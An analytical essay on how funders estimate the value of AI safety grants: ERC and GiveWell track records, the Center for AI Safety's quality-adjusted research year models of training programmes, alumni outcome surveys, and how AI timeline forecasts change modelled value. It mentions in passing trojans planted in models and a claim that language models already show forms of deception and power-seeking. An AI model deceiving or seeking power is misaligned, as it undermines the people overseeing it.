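Science funders have much larger samples. *The ERC pioneering years* (2024), published by the European Research Council, reviews a random sample of about 40% of the completed projects that the council, a European Union agency for basic research, funded in its calls for proposals from 2007 to 2013. The projects typically lasted five years, and reviewers assessed them two years after they ended. The reviewers worked in 25 panels of three or four scientists and read the projects' publications as well as their final reports.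 Nobody reviewed a project they had helped to select.

Over seven rounds of review, the panels judged that 20% of the projects had produced a scientific breakthrough, 58% a major advance, 20% an incremental contribution and 2% nothing appreciable. The shares were fairly stable from year to year. In the 2020 round, which covered 225 of 823 projects, the panels found breakthroughs in 17.9% and major advances in 63.5%, according to the European Research Council (2021).

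A modeller could therefore take a success rate of 20%, 78% or 98% from the same projects, depending on the definition. Even 20% seems too high, since the council defined a breakthrough as revolutionary work that created or rapidly changed a paradigm, or tools that spread quickly through a field. The reviewers were independent, but they may have been lenient because they were grading work in their own fields for an agency that wanted to know whether its money had been well spent.

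The panels described about 65% of the projects as high-risk and high-gain, and 83% of the breakthroughs came from that group, so about 26% of the risky projects produced breakthroughs, compared with 10% of the others. These results are less encouraging than they look, because the panels judged the risk after they knew the results, and a project that changed its field probably seems bolder in hindsight. Riskier projects should fail more often, but in the 2020 round, 88% of the projects described as risky produced at least a major advance, compared with 81% of all projects.

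Apart from general underperformance, the reason reviewers gave most often for weak results was that a project had been too ambitious, for example because the researcher underestimated how hard it would be to collect data or build an instrument. All of these projects had passed a demanding expert review, which is a good reason not to trust a plan just because experts found it convincing. Reviewers recommended testing the critical hypothesis early. A funder of speculative AI research could do this by funding two months of work before committing to a year.

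The council's grants went mostly to established scientists or promising younger ones at universities and institutes, so its success rates are probably too high for an independent researcher with an untested idea. The council also found that the share of breakthroughs held steady as it increased its grants from nearly 300 a year to 900. If the same were true in AI safety, the average past grant would be a good guide to the next one. But the council says it has enough excellent applicants to make twice as many grants, and an AI safety fund may run out of strong applicants sooner.

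### How well funders predict results

A grantmaker who has met the applicant may predict a grant's outcome better than any base rate would. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, tested this at Open Philanthropy, where staff can attach forecasts to a grant when they recommend it. A typical forecast was a 60% chance that the grantee would hire certain staff by a certain date. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 of them as true or false, and 51% of those came true.

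The forecasts were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events staff gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time, but forecasts above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight of these forecasts, so the size of the error is uncertain.

Somebody who said 50% every time would also have been well calibrated, so Prieto calculated the Brier score as well. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50%.

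The score is modest because resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, was only 0.037 out of a maximum of about 0.25. The square root of 0.037 is 0.19, so when forecasts were grouped by confidence, the share that came true in a group typically differed from the overall 51% by about 19 percentage points. Staff could therefore roughly distinguish events with a 30% chance from events with a 70% chance. That is useful for a grant decision, and most of the forecasts took staff only seconds or minutes.

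Open Philanthropy's record may make its staff look better at forecasting than they are. Staff usually scored their own forecasts, and they had given a true-or-false score to only 55% of those that were due. The forecasts also covered all of Open Philanthropy's work, including farm animal welfare, and were about milestones such as hiring rather than effects on existential risk.

GiveWell made 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023. From the 198 it had resolved, GiveWell (2024) found that it had been slightly too optimistic about events it considered likely and slightly too pessimistic about those it considered unlikely. It had also expected things to happen sooner than they did. In January 2022, for example, it gave a 60% chance that its best estimate of a water chlorination programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it did not have enough new data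 to update the estimate.

GiveWell has since begun to review whole grants, usually two to three years after making them. Its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a $17 million grant to pay Nigerian parents small sums for vaccinating their children. GiveWell had expected the grant to prevent about 4,000 deaths and now estimates 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as expected. The chlorination programme did worse than expected. GiveWell had predicted that about half of the people near its dispensers would use them, but only about a third as many did. The charity's own monitoring had shown much higher use, and GiveWell discovered the discrepancy only after another study raised doubts and GiveWell paid for an independent check.

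These programmes were supported by randomised trials, but GiveWell's estimates were still off by a factor of two or three. The reviews can be wrong too. Twelve days after publishing *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), GiveWell found an error in its new estimates for the vaccination programme and corrected them. AI safety funders should expect larger errors, because they often have only a grantee's own account of the results.

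### Successful projects that may not matter

Robert Miles received $39,000 for his AI safety videos, which had averaged about 20,000 views. The nine videos he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere classified the grant as more successful than expected, but he thought its value depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, and he could not tell whether they had.

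The same problem appears in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the blogger Scott Alexander's review of about $3 million in small grants to a wide range of projects. One grant funded a survey on whether the public would accept trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The researchers published their paper as promised, and Alexander liked it but could not tell whether it would change anyone's mind. Another grant supported a ballot proposal for a new voting system in Seattle. Voters rejected it but approved a rival system that the city council had proposed to compete with it, and Alexander wasn't sure whether to call this a success.

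He did notice that when he liked an idea but could not see how it would get beyond an interesting intermediate result, his early doubts were almost always right. This supports estimating the chance that a project meets its goals separately from the chance that anyone then uses the results.

A success rate is even less informative when a few projects produce most of the value. Alexander estimated that the companies that came out of his grants were together worth very roughly $50 million, much of it from one company. Charitable projects have no market price, but their value may be just as unevenly distributed, which is the main premise of hits-based giving.

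Suppose 48% of a fund's grants are ordinary successes worth one unit each, and another 1% are exceptional successes worth 100 units each. The average grant is worth 0.48 + 1 = 1.48 units. Raising the share of ordinary successes to 63% increases this average by only 10%, while raising the share of exceptional ones to 2% increases it by 68%. But if 1% of grants are exceptional, a sample of 23 has only about a 21% chance of containing one. Sempere's review can therefore help estimate the value of ordinary successes, but it provides almost no evidence about exceptional ones, which contribute more to the average. His top class doesn't isolate exceptional grants either, because it would include both a grant that did twice as well as expected and one that did a thousand times as well.

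### Old grants and new research

Advocates of modelling think that an imperfect base rate is better than none. Those who prefer judgement doubt that a funder can learn much about an application today from grants made in 2018. In 2021, commenters on Sempere's review pointed out that the fund had already changed a lot since making the grants.

AI research has changed far more. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples from its first round, announced in late 2021. One team was writing software to check clinical trial designs and had made its method about ten million times as efficient. Then GPT-4 came out, and the team switched to AI safety. Another grantee was building a tutoring system that matched students' answers to prepared feedback, an idea the grantee now calls "quaint". Someone who estimated either project's chances from the record of similar software would have missed the main reason its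 plans changed.

Waiting for better evidence makes this problem worse. The European Research Council graded its projects about seven years after funding them. On that schedule, a funder would get the result of a 2026 grant in 2033.

A modeller who thinks the old grants are only partly relevant can give them less weight, for example by counting each as a quarter of a grant. With 11 successes and 12 failures, this keeps the estimate at 48% but widens the 90% range from 32–64% to roughly 20–75%. The grant's expected value stays the same, but new results change the estimate more. If two of the fund's next ten grants succeed, the estimate falls to 32%, compared with 40% if the old grants had counted in full.

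Some patterns in who succeeds will probably last longer than the success rate. Experience correlated with success in Sempere's review, and Alexander was disappointed to find that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups. The European Research Council found slightly more breakthroughs among its senior grantees than among early-career ones. None of these comparisons shows that experience caused the success, and a funder who relied too heavily on experience would rarely support anyone new. But the comparisons come from different fields and periods, so a funder has more reason to trust them than the 48% success rate.

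## Valuing training programmes in researcher-years

If experienced grantees do better, a funder might pay to give more people experience. Courses, fellowships and student groups do this, and such programmes in AI safety have received at least $70 million, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026). A grant to one of them is valuable if it changes careers. Some trainees become safety researchers when they otherwise wouldn't have, and others start sooner or choose better topics. Most trainees haven't chosen a project yet, so a funder can't judge the grant by whether a project succeeded. Modellers instead estimate how much useful research the trainees will do and subtract what they would have done anyway.

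### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 models measure the result in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of research that scores 1 on every row of this table:

| Factor | What counts as 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks | In proportion |
| Role | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
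| Ability | Average machine learning researcher | About 0.9 to 1.5 for the students in the models |
| Topic | Adversarial robustness | Trojans 10, the most relevant topics 100, topics with little bearing on safety 0 |
| Productivity | The peak of the researcher's career | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Timing | Research done now | 0.8 for research done a year from now |
| Staying | Certain to be working in AI | The probability of still working in AI |

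Researchers in adversarial robustness try to make AI models resist inputs designed to fool them. Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can set off with a trigger.

The factors multiply, and the modeller adds up the product over the next 60 years:

*QARYs per trainee = role × ability × ∫ (time × topic × productivity × timing × chance of staying) dt*

The programme's benefit is the trainees' total with the programme minus their total without it.

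*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each graduates in two years and has a 2% chance of then working as a research scientist on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Every other factor is 1, so each student is expected to produce 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme, the students would have worked on topics valued at zero. The benefit is therefore 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

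The result depends heavily on the assumption that none of the students would have done the same research without the programme. If half of them would have, the result falls to 29 per $1 million.

### Adding the factors one at a time

The Center then replaced the invented numbers with estimates for real programmes. One of them, a $50,000 scheme, pays undergraduates to work on machine learning safety research. Its estimate changes like this:

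| Factors included | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost and number of students | 28 | 560 |
| Plus career chances and role | 130 | 2,600 |
| Plus ability and topic | 900 | 18,000 |
| Plus productivity, staying and timing | 17 | 340 |

The first row implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each, nearly a tenth of the cost per student in the invented programme.

For the second row, the Center estimated each student's chances of taking safety research seriously, getting into a top PhD programme and finding a research job. It then weighted the possible jobs by role. Under these weights, a 1% chance of becoming a professor adds as much as the certainty of becoming an engineer. The overall effect is the same as raising the original 2% chance of becoming a scientist to about 9%.

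The third row multiplies the estimate by seven. These students have about average ability, so nearly all of the increase comes from the assumption that they will work on topics much more relevant than adversarial robustness.

The last row divides the result by about 50 because most of the students' research is years away, each year of delay reduces its value by 20%, and some of the students will leave the field.

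These last adjustments lower the student programmes' estimates by broadly similar factors, so they change the ranking much less than the totals. They cut the estimate about 20-fold for a student group that includes PhD students, who will produce research soon, and about 70-fold for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme with scholarships for high school students.

### A gap of 6,000 to one

The Center applied the same method to events for professional researchers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and to a prize competition for detecting trojans. It also estimated the value of simply paying one researcher, as a baseline:

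| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
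| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social looks about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. Nearly all of the gap comes from the cost per person, which is about $15 for the social and, based on the number of students the model implies, about $80,000 for Atlas. The Center's numbers imply that an evening at a conference benefits safety research about as much per person as ten days of teaching and a scholarship, at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 QARYs. The social's guests are already researchers, many of them professors, while the Atlas students are in high school and years away from doing any research.

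The assumption behind this surprising result is less extravagant than it sounds. The Center guessed that the social would raise the relevance of an average guest's later research by less than 0.1 on the topic scale. One guest in a thousand switching from a topic worth 0 to a topic worth 100 would raise the average by 0.1. With about 300 guests, this is roughly a 30% chance of redirecting one person. A sceptic could just as reasonably guess 3%, and no study of the guests' later papers could distinguish the two. The result also applies only to the first few thousand dollars, because a conference needs only a limited number of socials.

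The role weights also affect the ranking. When the Center added them, the social went from about 19 times as cost-effective as the trojan prize to about 110 times, because professors came to the social while the prize attracted many engineers. Senior academics train students and set research directions, but nobody has measured whether a professor's year is worth ten of a scientist's or a hundred of an engineer's.

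Topic relevance could change the results even more, and the weights are the opinions of the Center's staff. The staff rated research on stopping AI systems from seeking power ten times as highly as research on trojans. A hypothetical prize for research on power-seeking, with $15,000 less in awards, scores 9,900 QARYs per $1 million instead of 390. The Center acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could lead to final results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

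Atlas's organisers were too busy to help, so even the quick guesses about it came from outsiders. The Center tried to compensate by leaning towards optimism about other people's programmes, which makes Atlas's last place a little more convincing.

The Center also tested the student results by changing some of the less controversial inputs. A programme's cost-effectiveness changed by a factor of three or more in only one case. But the test raised or lowered students' chances of getting a research job by a factor of only about 1.3, which is too narrow a range because nobody can predict the careers of 19-year-olds that precisely.

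### Readers' questions about the baselines

Several readers couldn't see how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One of them worked out most of the explanation, and the Center confirmed it. The hypothetical scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and moves from a topic valued at 0 to trojans, valued at 10. Multiplying ability by the gain in topic value gives 100 QARYs, and small reductions for timing and productivity bring this down to 84.

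The PhD student starts from the same 100 but counts as a tenth of a scientist, works at about half of peak productivity, and does much of the research later. Over five years, this comes to 8.7 QARYs. When readers asked why a student counts for so little, the reply was that few students become scientists and that scientists' work is cited far more often.

These explanations account for the arithmetic but do not justify assuming tenfold ability. The Center likened this to assuming that a funder can reliably pick unusually productive people, an assumption it did not make for the training programmes. One reader searched the published code for the factor of 10 and found ability set to 1 in every parameter file. If the scientist has average ability, the baseline falls from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1 million, and every programme except Atlas does better than paying a researcher directly. Whether training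 people is better than hiring them therefore depends on how well the funder can spot talent.

Another reader asked which inputs came from participant surveys and which from staff views. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* attributes the defaults to practitioner surveys and staff expertise together, so a funder who trusts one more than the other can't easily separate them.

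### Cost per new researcher

A simpler method is to divide a programme's cost by the number of researchers it adds to the field. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams, hired the consultancy Arb Research to make such an estimate. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, though a colleague did the analysis.

Arb looked up 101 people who had taken part in three online camps. Of these, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety since the camp and nothing before it. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (8%) who had plausibly changed direction. It settled on a range of 5 to 10% for this share. A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, depending on how much it pays its staff and participants. A new researcher therefore costs about $6,000 to $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000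 and $30,000.

Survey results were less favourable. Four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in their move to safety research. If it was pivotal for none of the 225 people who did not reply, the rate is 1.6%, and a new researcher costs roughly $38,000 to $190,000.

Arb's estimate can be converted only loosely into QARYs. Someone at Arb first assumed that each recruit would do ten discounted years of research, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million at $30,000 per recruit. A commenter pointed out that under the Center's 20% reduction per year, even an endless career adds up to only five years, and that engineers count for a tenth. Using the same data about the camp, Arb revised its figure to about 75, or roughly half that if recruits need three years to get started.

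QARYs count only researchers, so a fellowship that places people in government would score zero. Neyman's "admittedly wild guess" in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* was that a funder could create one additional career in AI governance for $500,000 to $1 million. Neyman assumed that slightly more than one fellow in ten would have such a career because of the fellowship. At 15%, that works out to $75,000 to $150,000 per fellow. If each percentage point of Bores's chance of winning kept costing $85,000, a guaranteed win would cost $8.5 million, enough to create about ten careers. Neyman thought ten average careers were worth substantially less than Bores in Congress, though perhaps not ten times less.

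Neyman's price is at least 16 times Arb's middle estimates, but the two measure different things. Arb counted people who had published something, after a camp that many attended part-time. Neyman priced a full-time career after a paid fellowship.

### What graduates do next

MATS, the mentoring programme, says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded organisations. BlueDot, which runs online courses, says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". On its website, BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

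MATS, which publishes more detail than most training programmes, found in its 2024 survey that 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, either in a job or independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in late 2025 and got 123 replies. In each recent cohort, between 83% and 100% of respondents said they worked at an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply, and treats the survey as evidence of an upper bound on what the programme achieves. The same analysis also summarises these percentages as "50–80%+", so "AI safety organisation" needs a fixed definition before any count.

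ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills used in safety research, surveys participants at the start and end. Its May–June 2026 course had 571 applicants, and 26 people completed it. At the end, six had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months. ARENA discloses that all six had received their offers before the course began, so the course caused none of them. A programme that reported only the share of graduates with jobs could have taken credit for all six. Another six participants were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of their time at ARENA.

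In a survey on the last day of ARENA's January–February 2026 course, 24 of the 29 participants said they were applying for full-time safety jobs or planning to. The count for the previous course was 23. These surveys record intentions, but a funder needs to know how many of those people are doing safety research two years later.

ARENA's participants also estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. If the course's only effect was to save each of them 4.6 weeks, it saved about 120 weeks of work in total, or 2.4 research years before any adjustment for quality. One participant thought the main benefit was instead the structure and motivation to study the material at all.

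### What trainees would otherwise have done

These figures describe what happened after the training, but a model also needs an estimate of what would have happened without it. For most programmes, this estimate is the weakest input. Applicants are already interested in AI safety, and the programmes choose the most promising of them. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have come without any stipend. Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety, points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way into the field.

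Most programmes estimate their effect simply by asking their alumni. In the same survey, 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that is hard to use because it combines the two answers. For BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, 123 graduates, or 37%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety two years later. Eighteen of them already were when the course began, and BlueDot estimated from their plans and survey answers that 20 would not have been doing so without the course. Those 20 are 6% of everyone who took the course and about a sixth of the 123.

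Even an accurate answer covers only the trainee's career. If a graduate takes a job that someone equally good would have filled, the field has gained little. The Center's models compare only trainees' careers, so they count such jobs at full value. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, in a field that is mainly short of experienced people such as mentors and managers. If that is right, many junior jobs would have been filled anyway.

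An invented fellowship shows how much both questions matter. It costs $50,000 per fellow, and 75% of fellows go on to work in AI safety:

| What the funder counts | Share of fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gets a safety job | 75% | $67,000 |
| Only those who would not have got one otherwise (60% would have) | 15% | $333,000 |
| Half of those, because others would have filled the remaining jobs equally well | 7.5% | $667,000 |

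The last figure is ten times the first and falls within Neyman's range for governance careers.

Ryan Kidd of MATS objects that getting people into jobs they would never have had is not the programme's main goal. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants and tries to get them into safety work as fast as possible. Speeding people up is a reasonable goal, and QARYs can measure it. The Center discounts research by 20% per year, so bringing an entire career forward by a year is worth a fifth as much as creating that career, and MATS would need to speed up five people by a year to match one new researcher. Programmes may also save employers time by screening candidates, but neither QARYs nor the invented fellowship includes this.

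### Comparing trainees with applicants who just missed out

Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published its full cost per outcome. The audit may miss evidence that funders keep private. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS, but outsiders can't check them.

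Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above each programme's cutoff with those just below it. Their scores are so close that luck probably decided many of the cases. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior safety researchers twice, the average rating barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. Programmes already have the scores, and researchers could use public profiles to check who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. They would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data.

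One programme is too small to measure its effect by comparing applicants just above and just below its admission cutoff. Suppose 75% of those just above the cutoff end up in safety work, compared with 60% of those just below it. A study would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and MATS admits only about 120 fellows at a time, most of them well above the cutoff. Several programmes would have to pool their data.

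Rejected applicants may also get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants in 2026 had applied before. If a quarter of the comparison group later received similar training, the 15-point difference would shrink to about 11 points, and the study would need about 260 people in each group to detect it.

A commenter who has worked with the training programme ML4Good raised the harder problem that the best three people in a class of 15 may have more impact than the other 12 together, and a study of borderline applicants does not measure their impact. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for ordinary jobs but less so for new organisations. The head of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, says the organisation would not exist without MATS.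 A study near the cutoff can therefore help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

Admitting some applicants by lottery would give better evidence, especially if the lottery included strong applicants. Kidd opposes this for MATS because its mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they teach, and because useful results would take 6 to 18 months. The first objection is serious for a programme built around a few mentors, but weaker for large online courses, which could draw lots among applicants they rate about equally.

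Settling most of the dispute would require several programmes to follow everyone who applied in a given year, including those they rejected, for at least three to five years. The programmes would need to publish their definition of success beforehand and have outcomes recorded by people who didn't know who had been admitted. Employers who hired a graduate could also report whom they would have hired instead and how much worse that person would have been. ML4Good made a start after the audit came out by publishing its own assessment, with a response rate and full costs, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next class.

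Such a study would replace many of the Center's guesses with data, including how many students enter research, how soon they start and how many stay. It would also show which topics they work on, but funders would still disagree about whether a year spent on one topic is worth ten years on another.

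## How AI timelines change a grant's modelled value

The value of a grant for future work depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching human experts in every field. A study that followed this year's training applicants for three to five years would produce results between 2029 and 2031. Some forecasters expect AI to be doing nearly all AI research by then. If they are right, many of the trainees will start work too late to matter.

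Timelines enter a model in several places. The research may come too late for the systems that cause the danger, or concern the wrong kind of system. The field may have grown so much that one more researcher adds little. Or AI may by then do the same research more cheaply. A modeller can give each possibility its own factor:

*value of later work = value of the same work today × chance that it comes in time × relevance × effect of crowding × share that AI would not do anyway*

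Every factor is 1 for work done today, and most fall as the delay grows. Relevance may rise instead, because a researcher who starts in 2030 can study the models of 2030, while results from today's models may not carry over to them.

### A window that may close

The simplest model replaces all of these factors with one yearly chance that the window for useful work closes. If that chance is 20%, a research year that begins *k* years from now is worth 0.8^*k* present research years. A project done this year is worth 1. A trainee who starts research in three years and works for ten is worth:

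*0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + … + 0.8¹² ≈ 2.3 present research years*

If the chance is only 5% a year, the same trainee is worth about 6.9.

| Yearly chance that the window closes | Project this year | Ten-year career starting in three years | Ten-year career starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 1 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The trainee is worth more than the project unless the yearly chance exceeds about 31%, but adding a researcher to the field usually costs more than a year's project. Suppose a fellowship spends $333,000 for each researcher it adds, and paying an existing researcher for a year costs $100,000. At a 5% yearly chance, the fellowship buys present research years for about $48,000 each, about half the direct price. At 20%, they cost about $146,000 each. The two options break even at about 15%. This comparison favours training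 because it leaves out the new researchers' future salaries.

### The Center for AI Safety's discount rate

The Center for AI Safety's models of training programmes use the same arithmetic. They reduce the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, a figure called the research discount rate. At that rate, one research year now is worth as much as about six research years in eight years' time, which is roughly when a student now entering the third year of university would finish a doctorate.

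The Center's main reason, given in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, is that new subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers work on neglected problems and can influence everyone who follows. For example, if interpretability research had started a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. The Center thought even 30% was plausible, and that short timelines would push the rate up.

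Neglect alone is a weaker reason to favour early work than it seems. If an extra researcher solves an easy problem this year, whoever would have solved it next year moves on to a harder one. By the time advanced AI arrives, the field may have solved the same number of problems as if the extra researcher had joined later. Early work has a lasting advantage if it attracts or redirects people, as in the interpretability example.

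If the 20% discount covers only the growth of the field, a modeller who also sees a 20% yearly chance of the window closing should apply both. Each year of delay then cuts the value by 36%, and the trainee is worth 0.7 present research years, less than the project. But if the discount already includes short timelines, applying both counts them twice.

Others think later research is worth more, because the most useful safety work needs more advanced models and better concepts. Someone who values each later year 20% more than the one before would value a research year today at 0.23 of one eight years from now. The trainee is then worth about 45 present research years, or 7.4 after including a 20% yearly chance that the window closes. The Center replied that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, so researchers could learn a lot from them. It also expected tests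 of AI behaviour to remain useful even if the design of AI systems changed.

Changing the rate affects some of the Center's rankings:

- A higher rate favours programmes for working researchers over programmes for students. At very low rates, the scheme that pays undergraduates to do research comes first overall.
- Among the student programmes, the university group, with its PhD students, ranks first at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones.
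- The programmes for working researchers keep the same order at every rate, since they all affect research at about the same time.

At the default rate, the undergraduate scheme scores only a little below the trojan detection prize, so a slightly lower rate would probably reverse their order.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In early November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after three months inside Anthropic that the company was making progress about twice as fast as a year earlier. Several forecasters then shortened their timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

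Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can speed up its own development so much without far more computing power. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of such an explosion in the next three years and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The other debater, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

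That month, Kokotajlo's group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

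To run the example, a modeller can turn each forecast into a constant yearly chance, counted from the start of 2027:

| Forecaster | Forecast as entered | Yearly chance | Value of the trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 50% by 2040 | 5% | 6.8 |
| Patel | 50% by 2030 | 21% | 2.2 |
| Kokotajlo | 50% before 2029 | 29% | 1.2 |
| Christiano | One in three within a year | 33% | 0.9 |
| AI Futures Project | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% | 0.07–0.8 |

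The 5% annual chance used for Erdil implies a 15% chance over three years, which fits Erdil's own range. Patel gave no probability, but if "by 2030" means an 80% chance by then, the trainee's modelled value falls from 2.2 to 0.5.

The last two rows are even less certain, because a forecast for one year is weak evidence about the years after it. Suppose Christiano's one-in-three chance is right for 2027, but the chance then drops to 5% a year because the explosion didn't happen. The trainee would be worth 4.8 present research years instead of 0.9. A funder valuing training has to ask forecasters what they would expect after 2027 if there were no explosion that year.

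The forecasts also concern different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates the time until AI takes over AI research from the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, among other milestones. The first is the natural point to stop counting benefits from a grant that trains researchers, and the second is the natural point for a grant that pays for lobbying.

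Even one group's forecasts can move quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value above all their human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. If its arrival closes the window, this change cuts the trainee's value from about 1.6 present research years to less than 0.4.

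### Averaging over possible dates

Modellers sometimes enter a single date for when the window closes, such as the start of 2030. A trainee who would only start work then has no useful years, so the model gives the training no value. If the window is instead equally likely to close in one year or in five, the average is still three years, but the trainee gets two useful years if it closes in five. The expected value of the training is then 1, the same as for the one-year project.

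Using the average date can also overstate the value of training. If the window is equally likely to close in 3 years or in 33, the average is 18 years, long enough for the trainee to complete all ten years of work. But the expected amount of useful work is five years, because in half the cases the window closes before the trainee starts. The results differ because useful years stay at zero until the trainee starts and stop increasing after ten years of work, instead of rising steadily with the date.

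The better method is to calculate the grant's value under each forecast and average the results, weighted by how likely each forecast is to be right. With equal weight on Erdil's, Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, the average is 3.4 present research years. Averaging their yearly chances first gives 18%, which produces a value of 2.6.

Two-thirds of the 3.4 comes from Erdil's forecast. A funder who is certain Erdil is wrong should use 1.7 instead, so the case for long training depends mainly on the chance that AI develops slowly. If the window is still open in three years, the weight on Erdil's forecast should rise from a third to a half.

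### When AI does the research

So far the example has assumed that a researcher's work is worth nothing once the window closes. That may be right if the window closes because of a catastrophe. If it closes because AI can do research, human researchers might still contribute something, perhaps even more than before.

Suppose the yearly chance of automation is 20%. If a human research year is still worth a tenth as much after automation, the trainee's value rises from 2.3 to 3.1. If each person instead directs a team of AI researchers and gets three times as much done, it rises to 25. The assumed value of human research after automation can therefore matter more than the choice between Patel's timelines and Erdil's.

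According to figures collected by Patel, Anthropic judged that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel expects this share to keep growing because much of AI research consists of well-defined problems with answers that AI can check, and current AI is very good at these. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees that models will become superhuman at the engineering but not that they will change dramatically in nature. He thinks easier engineering can make good ideas much more valuable than good execution (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). If so, a grant to someone who chooses important problems may gain value, while a grant to someone who writes code for other people's experiments may lose it.

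Safety work done before automation could also influence the automated research. Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are improving one another. People would then need a way to check those systems' safety results. A tool that helps with this may be worth many years of ordinary research, but only if it is ready in time.

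Automation also gives funders a reason to save money. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, 2026) discusses why donors might pay for AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. Suppose $100,000 buys either one human research year now or ten equally good AI research years later, but the later work has a 30% chance of coming in time. Saving the money buys three research years in expectation. If the chance were below 10%, spending now would be better.

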